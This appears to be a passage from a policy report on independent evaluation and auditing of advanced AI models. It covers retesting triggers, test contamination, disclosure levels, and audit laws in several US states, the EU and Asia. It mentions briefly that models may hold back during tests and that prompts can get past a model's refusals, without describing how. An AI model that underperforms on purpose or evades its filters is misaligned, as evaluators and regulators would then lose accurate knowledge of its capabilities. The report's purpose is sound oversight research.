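An evaluator would have all this information by the end of the test, so writing it down should take little work. The list of what was not tested is probably the most useful part for a regulator, and the part a developer has least reason to volunteer. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators record their plan before testing and mark any results that came from later exploration. If the laboratory had tried six budgets and reported only the two that suited its conclusion, a reader could discover this by comparing the report with the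 plan.

### How long a finding lasts

A report on a water sample doesn't expire, because it describes that sample on the day of the test. Anyone who wants to know about next month's supply needs another test. Calibration laboratories normally don't recommend a date for the next calibration on a certificate unless the customer has agreed to it, partly because they can't know how roughly the customer will treat the instrument.

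An AI evaluator has the same difficulty with a model that other people will modify and connect to new tools. Kalkar and colleagues would attach each finding to a written boundary that lists the version, the connected systems, the permitted and excluded uses, the users, and who makes the final decisions. A finding about a chatbot in one hospital would not automatically apply in another, and a new version would need a new assessment. Applied strictly, this could mean almost constant testing, because a company may adjust a chatbot's instructions or filters several times a month, so the evaluator has to specify in advance which changes require a new assessment.

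A finding about Heron 3 could also go out of date without any change to the model, as harnesses improved and computing got cheaper.

#### How quickly evaluators have to work

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader led for about seven weeks. An evaluation that takes 20 working days uses four of those weeks, which leaves three for writing the report and getting the developer's response. The biology experiment with novices needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone, so a new model would probably have taken the lead before it ended.

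This count suggests that evaluators should divide the work. Automated tests lasting a few days can cover each new version before release. Slower studies can establish what a given score means for a person's ability to cause harm, and evaluators can use the results to interpret later models' scores. The count does not measure how long a report stays useful, because people keep using a model after it loses the lead.

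Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. At the pace Epoch recorded, the lead would change about seven times between annual audits. Annual audits can check whether a developer tests every version properly, but they can't replace those tests.

#### Expiry dates, retest triggers and monitoring

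An expiry date is easy to enforce, and it covers unannounced changes because the finding lapses whether or not anyone reports one. But a developer could modify its model the day after the test and rely on the old result for months.

A retest trigger closes that gap by requiring a new test when the developer retrains the model, connects a new tool or removes a filter. But the developer usually knows about the change first and may decide it doesn't count. An evaluator could watch for unannounced changes by sending the same set of harmless questions to the public service every week. If it investigated every score outside the usual 95 per cent range, chance alone would cause two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05). A wider range would avoid most of these but miss smaller changes.

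Repairs should also trigger a retest. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving a company time to correct a problem. The evaluator would then test the correction and check for any new faults it caused. Any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

Continuous monitoring follows a system in real use, so it can reveal problems that testers didn't anticipate. But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, describe both best practices and validated methods for monitoring as nascent. Monitoring tends to find failures only after they happen, which may be acceptable when the failure is a mistaken refund but not when it involves a weapon. And if people can download the model, the developer can't see what most of them do with it.

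These methods have different gaps, so a report should list the triggers for a retest and also set a latest date for it. Alarming results from monitoring should bring the retest forward. Heron 3's three months are a guess, which evaluators could improve by recording how fast old models' scores rise with newer tools.

### How publication can spoil a test

A published question may end up in the next model's training data, as some SWE-bench Verified problems did, and a correct answer is then very weak evidence of the model's ability.

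ISED suggests keeping part of each test secret and comparing scores on the secret and published parts. Suppose an evaluator divides 200 questions at random and publishes half. A year later, a new model scores 85 per cent on the published half and 60 per cent on the secret half. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 25 points, so the model was probably trained on the published questions or close copies, and 60 per cent is the better estimate of its ability. But with 100 questions in each half, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

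ISED warns that developers can use published test questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a model can score higher just because it has trained on a test's format.

Some evaluators publish scores but keep the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The AI company Scale developed it with NIST's AI centre and tested about 30 models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent. Scale withheld the questions so that models would not have seen them before. According to MeriTalk's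 *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), NIST's new testing programme extends this approach to other organisations, which can submit their own data and learn how leading models perform on it.

Keeping the questions secret also hides faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. To limit this, independent reviewers could read a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share they find faulty.

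### Results that could help an attacker

The score itself is rarely dangerous. A criminal who learns that Heron 3 solved 58 challenges may know which model to choose, but has not learned how to hack. The prompts that got past a model's refusals, or the transcript of a successful attack, could be much more useful to him. This is a problem for worst-case reporting because the transcripts of the most alarming results are often the most dangerous.

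McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit such details if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers have good evidence if that party repeated the test with the secret prompts and got a similar score, but they learn almost nothing if it confirms only that it received the details. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest publishing sample questions with the hazardous parts blacked out.

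Some details need to stay secret only for a while. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and evaluators could do the same with a way around a chatbot's filter. This wouldn't work for an openly released model, since nobody can fix every copy, or for instructions for making a pathogen, which remain dangerous.

### Who should receive which findings

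Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory keeps its results confidential unless the customer agrees to release them or the law requires it. A manufacturer can therefore commission a test and never show anyone an unfavourable report. This rule is a poor fit for AI models because many of the people at risk are customers of neither the laboratory nor the developer.

Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of disclosure:

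| Readers | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report, including confidential details. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct something. |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts relevant to a dispute |
| The developer and the organisation using the model | Findings about their own system, without the other's secrets |
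| Standards bodies, certification bodies, validation institutions and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
| The public | The scope, overall result and limitations |

The third level would give a hospital evidence it can rarely get now about how a model performs in its own setting, without revealing the developer's secrets. The fourth may be hard to achieve for the most advanced models. If only five companies make them, readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous failure belongs to.

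The public level discloses too little. Readers would learn that Heron 3 did not pass, but not necessarily that it solved 71 challenges or how many attempts it had. Without those details, outside researchers couldn't recalculate the range or argue that the limit was too generous. Nothing in the specimen entry would help an attacker much, so an entry like it could be the public minimum. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies should not be able to suppress material findings. To prevent that, the oversight body should decide what counts as confidential, and the public statement should identify the kind of information withheld.

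### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

An evaluator who couldn't see the necessary records should be able to report "insufficient evidence" instead of pass or fail. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a valid outcome, and want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. They cite a Michigan case in which state auditors requested data about an automated system at the unemployment insurance agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and did not supply credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

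The finding will change a company's behaviour only if it has consequences. If the company can release a model anyway, it benefits almost as much from withholding records as from passing. But if every such finding blocks a release, a company could lose months because the science is immature. For example, no one can yet prove that a model is not holding back during tests.

A report that finds "insufficient evidence" should give the reason. If the company refused to hand over records that exist, the release should wait until it does. If no valid test method exists, the regulator has to decide on other grounds, and might allow a limited release with close monitoring. The oversight body should also check how often each evaluator reaches this finding, because an evaluator may use it to avoid telling a developer that its model failed.

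## What laws and voluntary schemes require

A developer can choose not to commission an outside evaluation, or ignore an unfavourable report, unless a law, a contract or a public promise prevents it. Several American states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026, and the European Union, some Asian governments and private certifiers also have schemes. These laws and schemes differ in whether they require an outside evaluation, set criteria for the evaluator's competence, separate the evaluator from the payer, prescribe methods, and address worst cases or margins.

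They also differ in what the outsider examines. Most of them require an audit of the developer's procedures, which can miss problems that testing the model would reveal. Suppose a developer promises to give every new model a biology test and to hold back any model that scores above 60 per cent. An auditor checks that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and kept the promise. An evaluator runs the test again, perhaps with better elicitation, and may get 75 per cent where the developer got 50. In that case, the developer would pass the audit even though its model was over the limit.

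### Illinois

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had safety laws for the largest AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The earlier laws rely mostly on developers' own assessments and disclosures, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

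The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

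These provisions do not require the auditor to test a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no minimum, so a developer could presumably describe a very limited arrangement.

Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These figures can't serve as limits in a test, because nobody knows which score corresponds to 50 deaths. Each developer therefore sets its own capability thresholds, and it may change them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose model came close to a threshold could raise the threshold and still pass the audit.

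The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the law describes a profession that does not exist. They are right that auditors have no recognised qualification, although an accounting firm could probably meet the wording by hiring a few experts. The bigger weakness is that the audit provisions don't require a public body to approve the auditor beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

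The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it, and the Act doesn't require the developer to change auditors after a set period. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

The Act is stronger on access. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows. State officials are also entitled to see only a redacted version, so they can't easily check whether the redactions hide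 something important.

### California and Connecticut

California regulates evaluators but does not require anyone to hire them. The governor signed the law on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, which is a little like a laboratory declaring its scope. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical experts and manage their conflicts of interest. Verification organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

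The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier draft, from June, that would have created a commission to write standards for compliance with state law and stricter standards for safety. The stricter standards would have covered a system's robustness, its foreseeable misuse, and whether its level of risk suited its purpose. The final law contains neither the commission nor its standards. The agency only has to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an evaluator.

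Lawmakers also reduced the legal protection that certification would give developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. At first, certification would have been a defence for a developer whose model had injured someone or damaged property. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. It still seems wise while test results establish so little, because protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

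Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's HB 5222, a law of May 2026, created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A small pilot is a reasonable way to test this incentive, provided the state also records whether verified systems cause less harm than similar unverified ones. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for evaluators, which the state could revoke if their methods became obsolete. That would address the problem of accredited evaluators who keep using methods that researchers have discredited.

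#### The auditor registry

California's second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who only measures a model's hacking ability would probably not have to register.

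The conduct rules are more detailed than those in SB 813 or the Illinois law. Auditors may not audit their own work, and may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such waiting period.

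The report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. Auditors must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. This requirement is weaker than the validation that ISO/IEC 17025 requires, because it does not apply to auditors who make no such claims.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, which analyses an earlier version of the bill, presents registration as preparation in case a later law requires audits. California will therefore have rules for auditors but little compulsory work for them, whereas Illinois will require audits with few rules about who carries them out or how. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first audits may start before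 any organisation is designated.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Two federal proposals would make assessment compulsory and license the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe one of them, the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026. Under the bill, organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. The bill also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

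The other proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license evaluators and would provide for audits twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and make evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity would protect an evaluator from a developer suing to punish it for an unfavourable report, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an evaluator that had merely been careless. Neither proposal had become law by October 2026. If Congress passes one, Illinois can accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own rules, but only if the federal audits are about as strict.

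Anthropic has asked for more than audits of procedures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compares advanced models to aeroplanes. He wants a qualified third party to test them for four kinds of risk, and wants authorities to be able to block a release. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would use such powers only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high bar protects developers from arbitrary bans but leaves no safety margin, because officials would have to wait until the danger was imminent.

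The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. According to Desai, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have an independent board committee oversee the findings, and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. That could require more than the Illinois audit, because someone has to attack a filter to find out whether it works, not just whether staff installed it. But the accord sets no standards for evaluators, so a company might also satisfy it with a document review. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to embed evaluators are separate from the accord and also voluntary.

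### The European Union

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

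The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist, but a developer could exploit it by offering terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms and the evaluators' replies.

The Code also comes closest of these instruments to requiring worst-case reporting. Testers must match the elicitation a realistic attacker could achieve and reduce the chance that the model performs below its ability. The Code's safety-margin clause applies to the decision made after testing. The Code doesn't set a number of attempts, a token budget or a rule for which score to report, so two evaluators could both follow it and produce very different worst cases.

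The EU uses notified bodies for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, as it already did for products such as medical devices and lifts. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. The manufacturer normally chooses and pays it. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality management and technical documents, and must run its own tests if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it. This combines an audit of procedures with a test of the product, which few of the other instruments do.

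However, most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk don't need a notified body. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can assess its own product. Notified bodies mainly check AI in products that already needed outside approval, along with some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The Act requires companies to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but leaves the threshold values to the companies and to European standards.

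### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's accreditation programme for firms that test AI applications is the closest of the Asian schemes to laboratory accreditation. It addresses the testers' competence, but companies hire them voluntarily, so the testers still depend on their customers. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies should try to get "high-impact" AI certified before offering it, and public bodies are to give preference to certified products. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to get certified, though mainly those that sell to the government.

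China is unusual in setting numerical pass marks. Under a standards committee's 2024 requirements for public chatbots, the provider must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be judged acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The provider may run these tests itself or hire a third party. The main purpose is to control content, including political content, so other governments would not want to copy the questions.

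The format is easy to check, but it has no guard band. A chatbot whose true share of acceptable answers is 89 per cent has about a one-in-six chance of getting 900 or more right out of 1,000. If the pass mark were raised to about 915, a chatbot below the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The requirement also applies only to the average, so a chatbot could pass with 100 bad answers all on the same dangerous subject.

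### Market certificates

Companies also buy certificates because their customers ask for them. Desai describes a joint offering from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. The accountants contribute SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its systems and data. AIUC contributes certification under its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter.

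Quarterly testing suits products that change often. If an agent develops a fault at a random moment, it will run for about six weeks on average before the next quarterly test, compared with six months before an annual one. An insurer loses money when a certified agent causes damage that its policy covers, so it has a reason to test strictly that an ordinary certifier lacks. That reason doesn't extend to harms outside the policy or to disasters too large for any insurer to pay for.

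### How the instruments compare

In this table, "not stated" means that the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, or Desai's account of the accord and AIUC-1, mentions no such rule.

| Instrument | Outside evaluation | Competence criteria | Who pays | Methods | Worst cases or margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | General | Developer | General auditing standards | None |
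| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Due by 2028 | Assessed company may pay | Evaluator proposes them | None |
| California AB 1405 | Voluntary | Registration, necessary skills | Audited company may pay | Recognised standards, if any | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | State approval | Not stated | State standards of risk | Not stated |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Every six months | Federal licence | Not stated | CAISI would develop them | Not stated |
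| Great American AI Act (draft) | Every six months | Federal licence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| White House accord | Promised | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests of models, with exceptions | General | Developer, normally | General principles | Both, without numbers |
| EU notified bodies | Some high-risk systems | Official designation | Manufacturer | European standards | Company sets thresholds |
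| China's chatbot rules | Optional | None | Provider | Sample sizes and pass marks | Average only, no margin |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Not stated | Certified company | AIUC's standard | Not stated |

No instrument in the table removes the company's control over payment, although the Gujarat experiment tested that change. A legislature could make this change without waiting for better science. Illinois, for example, could keep its audit as it is and have a public fund choose and pay the auditors.

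### New York City's warning and the supporters' reply

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) notes that there is little agreement about which AI risks matter most or how they might arise. In its companion article, CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example.

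On paper, that law does well on several of the five questions. Employers must have an independent auditor check a covered tool every year and must publish the results. The city prescribes the calculation. If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.75 for women. The auditor reports a ratio for each group, so readers can see which group is treated worst.

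The law has two other weaknesses. It covers only tools that largely determine a decision, so an employer whose recruiters have the final say can conclude that it doesn't apply. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, though some of the others may not have used such tools. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and keep using the tool unless somebody sues under ordinary discrimination law.

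Kalkar and colleagues have a similar concern about the newer American laws, most of which focus on catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models. A company can use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside evaluation. An applicant couldn't learn from an audit of the developer whether the screening was fair. But one law doesn't have to cover every harm, and a narrow law is a problem mainly if people assume it covers more.

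Opponents of AB 1405 argued that registration should wait for standards. According to Citizen Portal's unofficial summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. A supporter, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, called the bill "a good first step".

The supporters' best argument is that good methods will not appear until somebody has the job of using them. Anthropic argued this in 2024, in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The company thought it was unclear which standards would work, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Accreditation has often developed this way, with laboratories operating before anyone wrote detailed rules for them.

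The argument is sound only if the early scheme generates evidence, and California's laws only partly provide for this. Designated organisations must send the state an annual summary of their methods, and the agency must keep its criteria up to date. But neither law requires two organisations to assess the same system, or anyone to check a favourable finding against what the system later did. The agency could fill part of this gap by writing criteria that limit designation to organisations that take part in a yearly proficiency test and publish the results.
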